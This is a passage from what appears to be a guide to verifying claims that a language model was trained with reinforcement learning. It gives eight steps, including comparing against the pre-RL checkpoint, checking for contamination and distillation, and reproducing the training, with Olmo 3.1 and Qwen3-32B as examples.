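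1. Make it specific enough to be wrong. The phrase covers both a hundred updates on school math and months of practice in coding environments. Find out which checkpoint the training started from, how many updates it took, and what the tasks and verifiers were.
2. List which of these details the documents give. For Olmo 3.1 they give all of them. For most models the number of prompts or updates is missing, so the size of the effort stays unknown.
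3. Score the model with its own template and, for agent tasks, the developer's agent program. Repeat the test to measure the noise, and keep every output, including the failed runs.
4. Test the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning in the same way, with many attempts at new problems so that pass@k can separate new ability from greater reliability. If only the base model is available, the difference also includes the effect of instruction tuning.
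5. Look for memorized test problems, using problems from after the release as a control.
6. Consider whether the model could have copied its skills. Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024 after supervised tuning on R1's answers, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Long reasoning and high math scores therefore fit either explanation.
7. Repeat a small version of the training on an open base model, with several runs, a second framework and random rewards for comparison. A failure is weak evidence against the developer, since missing details can cause it, as in the DAPO team's first attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's result.
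8. Judge each part of the claim separately. For Olmo 3.1, an outsider can confirm the tasks, the method and the gain. For Qwen3-32B, good scores are consistent with the claim, but without the base model or the data, nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.
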